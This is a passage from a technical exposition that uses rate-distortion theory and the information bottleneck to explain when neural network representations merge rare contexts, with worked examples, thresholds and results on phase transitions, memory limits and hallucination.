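# Rate-distortion curves as a test of whether compressed AI representations generalise or over-generalise

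## What rate, distortion and over-generalisation mean

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory about lossy compression. It gives the limit on how accurate a description of a given length can be. It applies to neural networks because a network turns each input into internal states that keep some details and lose others. If two situations produce the same internal state, the network has to treat them alike from that point on. This helps when the difference between them does not matter, since whatever the network learned from one applies to the other. If the difference does matter, the network will get at least one of them wrong or hedge between the two.

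For example, a model might read a description of a building, keep a short summary of it, and later have to tell from the position of a light switch whether the lamp is on. In 99% of the buildings in its training data, the lamp is on when the switch is up. In the other 1%, the switches are wired the other way round, so up means off. The model can answer correctly in every building if its summary records the wiring. Without that record, it will answer "on" for every raised switch, which is right 99% of the time overall but wrong every time in the reversed buildings. The average score hardly shows this fault, but a rate-distortion curve might, because it plots how much the summary retains against how well the model can predict from it.

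### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The measure of information goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon wanted a number for the uncertainty in a random quantity X and put three requirements on it. It should vary continuously with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and it should come out the same whether a choice happens in one step or in several, with each later step weighted by how often it occurs. Only one formula meets all three, up to the choice of unit:

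H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

This is the entropy of X. Base-2 logarithms give it in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. The wiring of a randomly chosen building has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because a guess of "ordinary" is nearly always right. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. It is never larger than H(X).

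Mutual information is the size of the drop:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) point out in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that it also stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of their values. This is convenient for neural networks, whose internal codes have no natural units.

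The rate of a representation X̂ is the mutual information I(X;X̂) between the input and the representation. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, explain it by counting. If X has effectively 2^H(X) values, and 2^H(X|X̂) of them share a typical code, then the code sorts the inputs into about 2^I(X;X̂) groups. A rate of one bit therefore corresponds to two equal groups. The rate can differ from the entropy of the code. A code produced by a random number generator that ignored the input could have very high entropy, but its rate would be zero.

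The third quantity compares two probability distributions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

Suppose a forecaster announces the distribution q while outcomes follow p. The log loss, which is the standard training loss for language models, penalises each outcome by minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave it. KL(p‖q) is the average extra penalty for announcing q instead of p. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping them generally changes its value. If a model has lost the information about the wiring and gives "on" a probability of 99% for every raised switch, its extra loss is about 0.01 nats in an ordinary building and 4.6 nats in a reversed one.

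### The rate-distortion function

Lossy compression also needs a distortion function d(x,x̂), which measures how bad it is to use x̂ when the truth is x. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, give two common choices. One is 1 for any mistake and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of error. The other is the squared difference (x − x̂)². Distortion, written D, is the average of d over the data. The choice of d determines which errors count, and the theory doesn't specify which d to use. Because D is an average, a context that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight, however bad its errors are.

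The rate-distortion function is the smallest rate that keeps the distortion within a given limit:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all encoders p(x̂|x) with E[d(X,X̂)] ≤ D

An encoder here is any rule, deterministic or random, for assigning codes to inputs. The central theorem is that no code with a rate below R(D) can keep the average distortion within D, but codes that describe long blocks of inputs together can do so at rates arbitrarily close to R(D). Shannon defined R(D) in the last part of the 1948 paper as the lowest rate that meets a set standard of fidelity, and a 1959 paper of his gave the theory its present form.

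R(D) never rises as D grows, and it is convex. Inverting R(D) gives the rate-distortion curve, which shows the lowest distortion reachable at each rate. A real encoder can lie on the curve or above it.

The standard example is a Gaussian quantity with variance σ² under squared error, for which

R(D) = ½ log(σ²/D) for D ≤ σ², and 0 for larger D

With σ² = 1 and a permitted error of 0.25, the rate is ½ log₂ 4, which is 1 bit. Each further bit divides the error by four, so 2 bits reduce it to 0.0625. A simple encoder that uses 1 bit to record whether the number is positive or negative can achieve an error of about 0.36 at best, compared with 0.25 on the curve.

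Cover and Thomas also solve the case of several independent Gaussian components that share a limited number of bits. Suppose two components have variances of 1 and 0.01, and the total permitted error is 0.05. The optimal code uses 2.3 bits for the large component, which leaves an error of 0.04 there. It uses no bits for the small one and replaces it with its mean. In general, the optimal code drops any component whose variance is below a common threshold, rather than blurring every component in proportion. The choice depends on a component's variance, not on its importance to a later user.

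### The slope of the curve and the compression price

One can trace the curve without fixing D in advance, by minimising a weighted sum of the two quantities, I(X;X̂) + β E[d(X,X̂)]. Tishby and colleagues recall the standard result that the weight β equals the slope of R(D) with its sign changed:

dR/dD = −β

The reciprocal, γ = 1/β, is easier to interpret because it is the extra distortion per unit of rate saved, at the margin. Minimising distortion plus γ times rate gives the same encoders as minimising the sum above. In the Gaussian example, with rate in nats, γ = 2D, so γ is 0.125 units of squared error per nat at an error of 0.0625, and 0.5 at an error of 0.25. Because the curve is convex, each further unit of rate saved adds at least as much distortion as the one before.

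γ can be compared across tasks when distortion is measured in nats, as rate is, because γ then has no units. When distortion is a squared error, γ has mixed units, and its value is meaningful only relative to the scale of the data.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues saw a weakness in the older theory: someone has to supply the distortion function d. They used speech as an example. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so speech can be compressed enormously without losing a word. But few people could write down a distortion function on sound waves that would pick out the words. Tishby and colleagues proposed instead to choose a second variable Y, such as the transcript or the speaker's identity, and use its relation to X to determine what matters in X.

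The step from rate-distortion theory to their method is short. Let the cost of a code be the damage that it does to predictions of Y:

d(x,x̂) = KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x̂) )

This is the extra log loss from predicting Y with the code instead of the input. The best predictor that sees only the code has an average log loss of H(Y|X̂), and the best predictor that sees the input has H(Y|X). The average distortion is therefore

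E[d] = H(Y|X̂) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − I(X̂;Y)

The term I(X;Y) belongs to the data, and no encoder can change it. Nor can any code contain more information about Y than the input did, so the difference is never negative. Low distortion now means high I(X̂;Y), and the problem becomes the minimisation of

I(X;X̂) − β I(X̂;Y)

This is the information-bottleneck objective in its usual form. Dividing by β and adding the constant I(X;Y) turns it into the form with a price:

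[ I(X;Y) − I(X̂;Y) ] + γ I(X;X̂), with γ = 1/β

The first term is the information lost about the target, and the second is the penalty on rate. At β = 0 the best code puts every input into a single group, and as β grows without limit the code becomes as fine as the data allow. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies the bottleneck to large language models, with X as the preceding text and Y as the text that follows.

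Tishby and colleagues derived the divergence as the distortion from their objective, rather than assuming it. They found that the best encoder assigns input x to code x̂ with probability proportional to p(x̂) exp(−KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|x̂))/γ). Inputs therefore share codes almost freely when their predictions differ by much less than γ, and stay apart when they differ by much more. Unlike in ordinary rate-distortion problems, the distortion changes with the encoder, because p(y|x̂) depends on which inputs share the code. The usual iterative algorithm for solving the equations is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note.

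The same mathematics appears under other names. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy find a close variant in 1975 work by Witsenhausen and Wyner. *Exponential Error Bounds for Information Bottleneck Source Coding Problems* (2025) treats the bottleneck as a coding problem in which the receiver wants to predict a hidden target under log loss. It traces that link to Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues and later to Courtade and Weissman. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2020) presents the bottleneck as rate-distortion theory with the divergence above as the distortion.

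Both terms are in nats, and a code cannot hold more information about Y than it holds about X, so reducing the rate by one nat never has to lose more than one nat of relevant information. A constant code is therefore optimal when γ, the weight on rate, is 1 or more. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) works through the special case in which the input fully determines the target, as the wiring does for a raised switch. In that case, the best code keeps all the relevant information when γ is below 1 and becomes constant when γ is above 1. The code can lose distinctions gradually as γ rises only if the input leaves the target partly uncertain.

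### Merging, harmless and harmful

A context is a situation that can change the right answer to the same input. In the example, the input is a raised switch and the context is the wiring of the building. Merging two contexts means giving them the same internal code, so that later processing cannot distinguish them.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out what merging costs a model that predicts the next token, the next word or piece of a word. He considers a set of world states W, which play the part of contexts, an encoder that may put several of them under one code X̂, and prompts C on which the model has to predict the next token Y. The lowest loss that any predictor can reach with that encoder is

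H(Y|C,W) + I(Y;W|C,X̂)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for a predictor that knew the world state. The second is the error added by merging states, which equals the average divergence between the best prediction for each state and the blended prediction its group shares. It is zero exactly when the states in every group have the same best predictions on practically every training prompt.

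That condition defines harmless merging. Two buildings that differ only in the colour of their walls can share a code, and no prediction about lamps gets worse. Armstrong shows that averaging any encoder over the inputs that require identical predictions of the target keeps the information about the target exactly the same and lowers the rate by exactly the amount the encoder had used to tell those inputs apart. Most of what people mean by generalisation depends on merges of this kind. Dalla Riva shows that the lowest rate with no excess loss is the entropy of the grouping that puts together all the states with identical predictions and no others. At any lower rate, some group has to mix states that require different predictions.

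Over-generalisation means merging contexts that call for different predictions or actions in the use at hand. The same merge can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. For example, a summary that leaves out the wiring is adequate for estimating heating bills. Armstrong makes the same point about his theorem, which has to be checked again for each target. So a network can merge two contexts without performing worse on its training task, yet over-generalise when given a different task.

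A network can give a wrong answer in a rare context even if it has not merged that context with others. Dalla Riva therefore separates the loss due to the encoder from a "decoding gap", which arises when the distinction is present inside the model but the rest of the computation fails to use it. Letting a model reason step by step can narrow the decoding gap, but it cannot restore a distinction that the fixed weights do not make, meaning that the model responds identically to two states under every possible prompt. Encoder loss and the decoding gap look the same from outside the model but have different remedies, and only encoder loss is over-generalisation in the sense used here.

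How often the context appeared in training also matters. A rare context makes up a small share, ε, of the training data. The reversed buildings are rare, with ε = 0.01. Errors in them raise the training loss slightly, which puts some pressure on the encoder to keep them separate, and we can calculate whether that pressure outweighs the penalty for the extra rate. An unfamiliar context is absent from the training data, or so scarce that training put no measurable pressure on the encoder to distinguish it. If no training example came from a reversed building, merging the two kinds of wiring would add nothing to the training loss, and an optimal encoder would merge them under any positive penalty on rate. A curve computed from the training data would show no added distortion from that merge.

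An experiment by Dalla Riva shows the difference in a very small transformer trained on source code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. He varied the fraction of the training code that kept its brackets, then measured how much better the model predicted balanced code than code with shuffled brackets. With all brackets removed from training, the difference in loss was −0.002, effectively zero. With brackets in 10% of the code it was 0.46, and with brackets in all of it 0.78. No training example labelled code as balanced or unbalanced. Keeping brackets in a tenth of the code was therefore enough to produce more than half of the full effect. However, a tenth is still ten times the share of the reversed buildings, and bracket structure recurs on almost every line of the code that has it.

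## Predicting when compression starts to cost a rare context

A network that has to save on rate will give up some distinctions before others. Which ones go first depends on how much each distinction improves the predictions and how much rate it uses. Dalla Riva compares the two quantities exactly and obtains a threshold on γ, the compression price. Below the threshold the best code keeps two contexts apart, and above it the best code merges them. An analyst can calculate the threshold before measuring anything on a network, because it depends only on how often each context occurs and on the right predictions in each. (Dalla Riva writes β for the price.)

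### The split-versus-merge theorem

Suppose a model reads a description of a town, keeps a short summary of it, and then has to answer whether a given shop there opens on Sundays. Ordinary towns are the common context, and "yes" is right for 10% of their shops. Seaside resorts are the rare context, and "yes" is right for 90% of theirs. Resorts make up a share ε of the towns. The summary may or may not record that a town is a resort. We want to know which is better when the aim is to minimise

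J = average log loss + γ × rate

The loss here is the lowest any predictor could reach from the summary, so J measures the code alone and excludes later mistakes in using it.

A code that merges the contexts has the same value for every town, so its rate is zero. A code that separates them has two values, with probabilities 1 − ε and ε. Its rate is the entropy of that choice, which has its own name, the binary entropy:

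h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

For the loss, let P be the correct distribution over answers in ordinary towns and Q the correct distribution in resorts. With separate codes, the model can announce P in ordinary towns and Q in resorts, and it has no excess loss. With a merged code it has to announce the same distribution everywhere. The best choice is the mixture M = (1 − ε)P + εQ, because M matches the overall frequency of each answer. The model then loses an extra KL(P‖M) in ordinary towns and an extra KL(Q‖M) in resorts. The average of these is

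JS = (1 − ε) KL(P‖M) + ε KL(Q‖M)

This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of P and Q, with weights 1 − ε and ε. It is also the mutual information between the context and the answer.

Separating the contexts therefore lowers the loss by JS and raises the penalty by γ h(ε). It pays only if

JS > γ h(ε)

The critical price is the ratio JS / h(ε). In the example it comes out as follows, with losses and rates in nats:

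| Share of resorts, ε | Loss added by merging, JS | Rate saved by merging, h(ε) | Critical price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.146 | 0.325 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.0172 | 0.0560 | 0.31 |
| 0.1% | 0.00175 | 0.00791 | 0.22 |

Dalla Riva's theorem covers any number of contexts and prompts. Suppose a group of contexts has total share π and is split into two parts that hold fractions λ and 1 − λ of the group. The split lowers the loss by π times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two parts' predictions, averaged over prompts, and raises the rate by π h(λ). The π cancels, so the threshold depends on how rare a context is within its group, not on its share of the whole data. For example, suppose two kinds of resort each make up 0.1% of towns and have opposite Sunday habits. If the code already separates them from all other towns, separating them from each other is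 worthwhile whenever the weight on rate is below 0.53, the threshold for an even split.

### How the critical price falls with rarity

A simple formula for small ε explains the slow decline in the last column. When ε is small, M is almost the same as P. The term KL(P‖M) is then of order ε², and KL(Q‖M) is close to KL(Q‖P), so

JS ≈ ε KL(Q‖P)

In the binary entropy, the term −(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) is close to ε, so

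h(ε) ≈ ε [1 + ln(1/ε)]

Dividing the first by the second removes the factor ε:

critical price ≈ KL(Q‖P) / [1 + ln(1/ε)]

In the example, KL(Q‖P) is 0.8 ln 9, or 1.76 nats. The formula gives 0.314 at ε = 1%, where the exact value is 0.308, and it is more accurate at 0.1%. If only one town in a million is a resort, the critical price is about 0.12, so making resorts 10,000 times rarer than 1% lowers it by a factor of less than three. A rare context adds little to the average loss, but recording it also takes little rate, because the record is nearly always "ordinary". As the context gets rarer, the rate shrinks slightly more slowly than the loss, and this difference produces the logarithm.

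The formula fails when Q allows an answer that P rules out, because KL(Q‖P) is then infinite. This happens with the light switches. When the switch is up, the lamp's state reveals the wiring, so the mutual information between context and answer equals h(ε) and the critical price is 1 however rare the context is, in line with Armstrong's result. With a little noise, the critical price depends on rarity again. If one answer in a thousand is an exception in both contexts, the critical price is 0.94 at ε = 1% and about 0.47 at ε = one in a million. Rare contexts with clear-cut answers are therefore much safer from this kind of compression than rare contexts with noisy answers.

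How often the relevant question comes up matters more than how often the context does. The theorem averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence over all prompts, whether or not they bear on the distinction. Suppose that only one prompt in fifty is about Sunday opening, and that resorts and ordinary towns call for the same predictions on all the others. The benefit of keeping the contexts apart is then fifty times smaller, and the rate is the same as before. At ε = 1% the critical price drops from 0.31 to 0.006. If resorts had become fifty times rarer instead, it would have dropped only to 0.18. (Dalla Riva draws prompts independently of the context. If people asked about Sundays mainly in resorts, the sum would come out differently.)

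### Why averages hide the failure

Suppose ε is 1% and γ is somewhat above 0.31, so that the best all-or-nothing code merges the contexts. Merging them raises the average loss from 0.325 to 0.342 nats. If the model always gives the more likely answer, it now answers "no" for every shop, and its average accuracy falls from 90% to 89.2%. Accuracy stays at 90% in ordinary towns but falls from 90% to 10% in resorts.

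The increase in loss is just as uneven. In ordinary towns the loss rises by 0.0003 nats, because the mixture M gives "yes" a probability of 10.8% instead of the correct 10%. In resorts it rises from 0.325 to 2.01 nats. That 1.69-nat increase has a weight of one in a hundred in the average.

An ordinary test set could easily miss this. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than the drop of 0.8 points. At ε = 0.1% the drop is 0.08 points, and measuring it with a standard error of half its size would take more than half a million questions. Ten questions about resorts would show whether a model separates the contexts, since a model that does would get about nine right and a model that merges them would get about one right. But writing those ten questions requires knowing that resorts are a separate context.

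### The critical rate

The same example has a lowest rate at which the model can avoid all excess loss. In general this critical rate is the entropy of the grouping by identical predictions, a result that Dalla Riva calls the minimum-complexity theorem and proves in two steps. A code without excess loss can only merge contexts that have identical predictions, so each of its groups lies inside one group of that grouping. If G is the grouping and F is any finer one, then

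H(F) = H(G) + H(F|G)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when F and G are the same. So G has the lowest rate of all the codes without excess loss.

With two contexts, the critical rate is h(ε), which is 0.056 nats (0.08 bits) at ε = 1%. This is very little for a network whose internal states may hold many bits about the input, but a realistic input contains many such distinctions, and the rates of independent distinctions add. A thousand of them, each with a rare side that occurs 1% of the time, would need 56 nats. Dalla Riva notes that the critical rate depends on the training data and does not change with model size. More varied data can raise it by including prompts on which previously equivalent contexts require different predictions.

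The critical rate and the critical price describe the same two points on a graph of distortion against rate. The merged code has a rate of zero and an excess loss of 0.0172 nats, and the separated code has a rate of 0.056 and an excess loss of zero. The line between them slopes down at 0.31, which is the critical price.

### Several contexts at once

With many contexts, the thresholds also give the order in which groups merge. As γ rises from zero, the first pair to merge is the one with the smallest ratio of Jensen-Shannon divergence to binary entropy. The merged group has a different share and a different blended prediction, so one has to recalculate all its ratios. Dalla Riva calls the theorem local because it compares a code only with those that differ from it by a single split or merge. A larger rearrangement might give a better code.

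He checked how much this matters on two small collections of text for which he could calculate the best code exactly: Dante's *Commedia* in seven languages and the *Communist Manifesto* in ten. The contexts were the languages, and the prompts were short prefixes of text. For each collection, he found the best grouping of languages at every trade-off between rate and distortion, then compared each change in that grouping with the local rule's prediction. The rule predicted every change correctly for the *Commedia* and all but one for the *Manifesto*, where the best grouping changed by more than a single merge.

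The theorem is an identity, so it hardly needed testing. More usefully, the local rule nearly always found the global optimum, at least with ten contexts or fewer. But the languages were aligned translations of one text, so the checks probably provide little evidence about contexts as rare as 1%.

### Squared error and reverse water-filling

Rarity can matter far more when the distortion is a squared error. Cover and Thomas's rule for independent Gaussian components goes by the name of reverse water-filling. Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources*, call its variance threshold, here θ, the "water level". A component with a variance σᵢ² above θ keeps an error of θ and gets a rate of

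Rᵢ = ½ ln(σᵢ²/θ)

The code drops every component whose variance is at or below the level θ, which rises with the total permitted error. Each component it keeps has error D = θ. Since γ = 2D for a Gaussian component, θ = γ/2, and the code drops a component when γ reaches twice its variance.

A feature that is zero in the common context and equally likely to be +1 or −1 in the rare one has variance ε, so its cut-off under this rule is 2ε. A feature present in 1% of cases has a cut-off of 0.02, a hundred times lower than that of a feature which is always present. These cut-offs are in squared error per nat, so they can't be compared with the 0.31 above, but their rate of decline can be compared with the rate under log loss. Here the cut-off falls in proportion to ε, whereas under log loss it fell with the logarithm.

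Much of that difference comes from treating the rare feature as Gaussian when it is not. A better code could first record whether the feature is present and describe its value only if it is. *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (Wang and Gündüz, 2026) analyses codes of this kind for data from a mixture of Gaussians, in which a hidden label T determines which Gaussian each data point X comes from. If the encoder and decoder both know the label, the same water level applies in every Gaussian, whatever its share of the data. Conveying the label adds a rate of I(X;T), which is at most the label's entropy, or 0.056 nats for a 1% context. Wang and Gündüz prove that this two-stage code is optimal when the permitted error per dimension is below the smallest variance in any of the Gaussians. A code with enough rate to convey the label therefore preserves details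 of the rare context as precisely as those of the common one.

At very low rates, the code has too few bits for the full label. Wang and Gündüz show that the best code then keeps nothing once the rate penalty exceeds 2τ², where τ² is a "sub-Gaussian proxy", a measure of how quickly the tails of the distribution fall away. It is never smaller than the variance, and for rare events it can be much larger. Suppose a quantity is 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.0099, but the standard formula for a two-valued quantity gives τ² = 0.107. So the best code retains something about the rare event up to a penalty of 0.21, while the Gaussian rule would drop it at 0.02. For small ε, 2τ² is close to 1/ln(1/ε), so the threshold again depends on the logarithm of ε.

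The proportional cut-off therefore applies to methods that use only variances, such as principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance in the data. A network that can compute a nonlinear label for the context need not discard rare features so readily. The cut-off also depends on the objective. Qian and colleagues consider codes whose reconstructions must stay within an error limit and also have nearly the same distribution as the original data, a requirement used in image compression to produce realistic pictures. As long as both constraints bind, the optimal code gives every component some rate, including the smallest.

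### Soft codes and phase transitions

The split-versus-merge theorem compares codes that treat all cases of a context alike. A soft encoder can choose between codes at random, with probabilities that depend on the context. For example, it could mark some resorts as resorts and give the others the same code as ordinary towns. The optimal encoders of the information bottleneck are generally soft, and they can keep part of a distinction under compression pressure that would make an all-or-nothing code drop it.

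*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) gives the penalty per bit above which even the best soft encoder keeps nothing. This threshold equals the contraction coefficient, which measures how far the distribution of answers can move, relative to the mix of contexts, when that mix changes. The coefficient is the largest possible ratio of the KL divergence of the new answer distribution from the true one to the KL divergence of the new context distribution from the true one. In the example, the threshold is 0.37 at ε = 1%, compared with 0.31 for an all-or-nothing code.

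Solving the bottleneck equations for ε = 1% shows that the distinction between resorts and ordinary towns fades gradually as the compression penalty rises. The best soft encoder marks 91% of resorts at a penalty of 0.25, 63% at 0.31 and 24% at 0.35. It almost never marks an ordinary town by mistake. This partial merging would look like a model that handles some resorts well and treats others as ordinary towns, with no obvious pattern to the failures.

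A learning procedure may not find the best encoder, however. Wu and colleagues show that the fully merged code is a stationary point of the objective at every price, meaning that very small changes to it have no first-order effect. Whether such changes help depends on the second-order effect, and they start to help only when the price is below

[ Σ p(y|rare)²/p(y) − 1 ] / (1/ε − 1)

where the sum runs over the answers y, and p(y) is the overall frequency of each answer. At ε = 1% the sum is 7.51, so the price is 6.51/99, or 0.066. The full set of thresholds for the example is:

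| Share of resorts, ε | All-or-nothing code separates below | Soft code keeps something below | Small changes to a merged code help below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.066 |
| 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.007 |

For rare contexts, the last column falls roughly in proportion to ε. At ε = 1%, a better code than the merged one exists across a wide range of rate penalties, from 0.066 to 0.37, but any small change to the merged code makes the objective worse. A network that starts with the two contexts merged could therefore keep them merged throughout training, even though preserving some of the distinction would improve the objective. Real networks start from random weights, which rarely merge anything exactly, so this is a possible way for networks to lose rare contexts, not a firm prediction.

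Wu and colleagues tested when learning begins in networks trained with an explicit penalty on rate. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy stayed at chance until β, the reciprocal of γ, reached 3.25, and then rose sharply. The networks therefore learned nothing when γ was above 0.31, although zeros and ones are easy to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, again with 20% label noise, the predicted threshold was β = 1.0483, and the lowest β at which the networks beat chance was 1.048.

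Later distinctions appear in the same way. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) defines a phase transition as a value of β at which the current best code stops being a minimum of the objective, so a small change can improve it. Wu and Fischer prove that at each transition the code starts to capture the strongest remaining correlation between input and target, given what it already holds. In classification, this usually means that the code starts to separate another class. When they trained networks on four classes of digits with different amounts of label noise, the networks learned the classes from least to most noisy as β rose. Two of the predicted transitions closely matched the points where the networks began to learn a class, but the networks began to learn the noisiest class earlier than predicted. On CIFAR-10, their method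 predicted nine transitions. It located the early ones well but seemed to miss some later ones.

These results describe the order in which a network would lose its classes as compression increases. They are the best evidence here that trained networks follow the theory, but they concern the effect of noise. All the classes in these data sets are about equally common, so none of the experiments tests how the thresholds change with rarity.

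When the input and the target are both Gaussian, the transitions have an exact solution, which Wu and Fischer take from earlier work by Chechik and colleagues. The encoder drops a direction of the input when γ exceeds the fraction of that direction's variance that the target explains. The size of the variance doesn't matter, unlike in reverse water-filling, because only information that helps predict the target improves the bottleneck objective. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) describes the transition geometrically for two directions. Up to a critical amount of encoded information, the code reduces uncertainty along only one of them.

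How sudden a transition looks depends on the exact objective. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) reports that, for a binary input and a noisy binary target, the standard bottleneck encodes nothing until β is about 1.6. With an extra entropy term in the objective, the information rises gradually. So a measured curve without a sharp bend would not by itself show that a network has kept all its distinctions.

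### What the thresholds predict for an ordinary network

All these thresholds apply to a learner that minimises loss plus γ times rate. Wu and colleagues' networks did so approximately, because they put the penalty into the training objective. The usual training objective for a language model has no such term. Dalla Riva presents his objective as an explicit model of a pressure towards simplicity, and says he is not claiming that gradient descent minimises it. He also does not show that common ways of discouraging complexity, such as penalising large weights, would make a network merge contexts in the order of their thresholds.

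An ordinary network therefore has no known γ to compare with 0.31. The theorem can still rank distinctions by how soon compression should remove them. If one distinction has a critical γ of 0.31 and another has 0.006, any pressure that resembles a uniform penalty on rate should remove the second long before the first. An investigator could test that prediction without knowing γ, by training networks under increasing compression and recording which contexts fail first. This would still require listing the contexts in advance and estimating both their shares and the right predictions in each. The ranking cannot help with contexts missing from training.

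Compression may also blur weak distinctions without erasing them. Dalla Riva cites work by Elhage and colleagues on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Such a network might keep a feature of little use for prediction in a noisy form that is hard for later layers to decode, which would resemble a soft code more than a clean merge.

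The rate in these calculations measures only the information the summary holds about the current town. The model must also learn what Sundays are like in resorts and store that knowledge in its weights. Limited capacity in the weights can make the model lose a rare context even when the summary has plenty of room to record it.

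## When the limit is memory in the weights

A network's weights store all the information it has before it receives any input, and this information takes up the same amount of memory however often the network uses it. In the Sunday shops example, the weights have to store the rule that most resort shops open on Sundays, even while the model answers questions about ordinary towns. If resorts became ten times rarer, the rate needed to record them in the summary would fall to about a seventh of what it was, but the rule would need just as much memory.

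### What a fixed store should keep

Suppose the weights have room for B bits. Item i, which may be a single fact or a rule for a whole context, needs bᵢ bits, comes up in a share fᵢ of all predictions and lowers the loss by ℓᵢ each time. The best selection of items maximises the total saving:

Σ fᵢ ℓᵢ over the items kept, with Σ bᵢ ≤ B

If each item is small compared with the store, we can find the best selection by ranking the items by fᵢ ℓᵢ / bᵢ, which is their frequency times the loss avoided per bit. We then keep items from the top of the ranking until the store is full.

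Under a limit on memory, if two rules have the same size and save the same loss per use, the one for a context with a 10% share saves 100 times as much loss overall as the one for a context with a 0.1% share. (For the shops the ratio is 83, because a model without the rule would partly adjust its general prediction if resorts made up a tenth of all towns.) Under a limit on rate, the critical prices for the same two shares were 0.45 and 0.22, a ratio of only about two to one. A shortage of memory therefore threatens rare contexts much more than a shortage of rate does.

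*Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar rule for knowledge systems in general. Storing an answer is worthwhile if the resources needed to store it, divided by how often the question is asked, are less than those needed to work it out each time. Facts that are rarely needed or easy to derive are better retrieved from an outside source.

An item can be rare and still be worth storing. A learner that minimises the length of its model plus the length of the training data encoded with that model would keep any item that saves more bits over the whole training set than it takes up. Knowing the rule for resorts saves about 2.5 bits per question about a resort, so a 20-bit rule would make up for its length after eight questions. A large training set contains a huge number of rare items that meet this condition. The learner would leave them out only if its memory were too small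 for all of them, in which case more common items would take their place.

If training allocates memory in roughly this way, larger models should know rarer things. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews several studies that found this. In one, by Kandpal and colleagues, accuracy on rare facts rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, with an R² of 0.98 within the BLOOM family of models.

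### Why a full store produces confident errors

A memory too small for its facts must produce errors of some kind. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that under certain assumptions the best use of the memory is to retain every fact and confidently accept some false claims, rather than to forget some facts or become less sure of all of them.

Guo and Li start from a universe of u plausible claims, such as every possible pairing of a name with a phone number. Of these, n are true, selected at random so that no pattern helps identify them. The learner sees all the true claims in training and can treat every other claim as false, so it never has to guess about facts it has not seen. Later it receives a claim and returns a confidence between 0 and 1. Its memory is the mutual information between its weights and the set of facts. They study the limit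 in which true claims are very sparse, so that p = n/u tends to zero.

The theorem compares the distribution of confidence scores on facts, μ_F, with the distribution on false claims, μ_N. Pick a claim at random and let X record whether it is true. The score X̂ then carries I(X;X̂) bits about X. Over the whole universe this comes to u × I(X;X̂) bits, or I(X;X̂)/p for each fact, and the memory per fact cannot be lower than that except by an amount that vanishes as n grows. When p is small, the same approximation as for a rare context gives

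I(X;X̂) ≈ p KL(μ_F‖μ_N)

The factor p cancels, which leaves

memory per fact = KL(μ_F‖μ_N)

with logarithms to base 2. The lowest memory for a given level of error is the smallest value of this divergence among all pairs of score distributions that meet the error limits. Guo and Li also prove that some learners reach this value in the limit.

They then work out the best pair of distributions under log loss. Let the average loss be at most L_F on facts and L_N on false claims, both in nats. Unless these limits are so loose that no memory is needed, there is exactly one solution. Every fact gets the same confidence, x = exp(−L_F). A fraction q of the false claims gets exactly the same confidence x, and all other false claims get zero. The fraction is

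q = L_N / (−ln(1 − x))

and the memory needed is log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

With 10 bits per fact, q is 1/1024. If there are a million false claims for every fact, the model will be as confident in about 980 of them as it is in the fact. Each extra bit per fact halves that number. The model has merged these false claims with the facts, so no confidence threshold can reject them without also rejecting the facts.

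For an intuition behind this result, suppose a learner stores a short fingerprint of each fact and accepts any claim whose fingerprint matches a stored one. Every fact matches its own fingerprint, so the learner forgets nothing, but it also accepts some false claims that match by chance. Shorter fingerprints save memory but produce more chance matches. Computer scientists use data structures of this kind, called Bloom filters, to test whether an item belongs to a list.

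Guo and Li also cover a learner that has to answer yes or no and may forget some facts. If it wrongly rejects a fraction a of the facts and wrongly accepts a fraction q of the false claims, the memory per fact is

(1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/q] + a log₂[a/(1 − q)]

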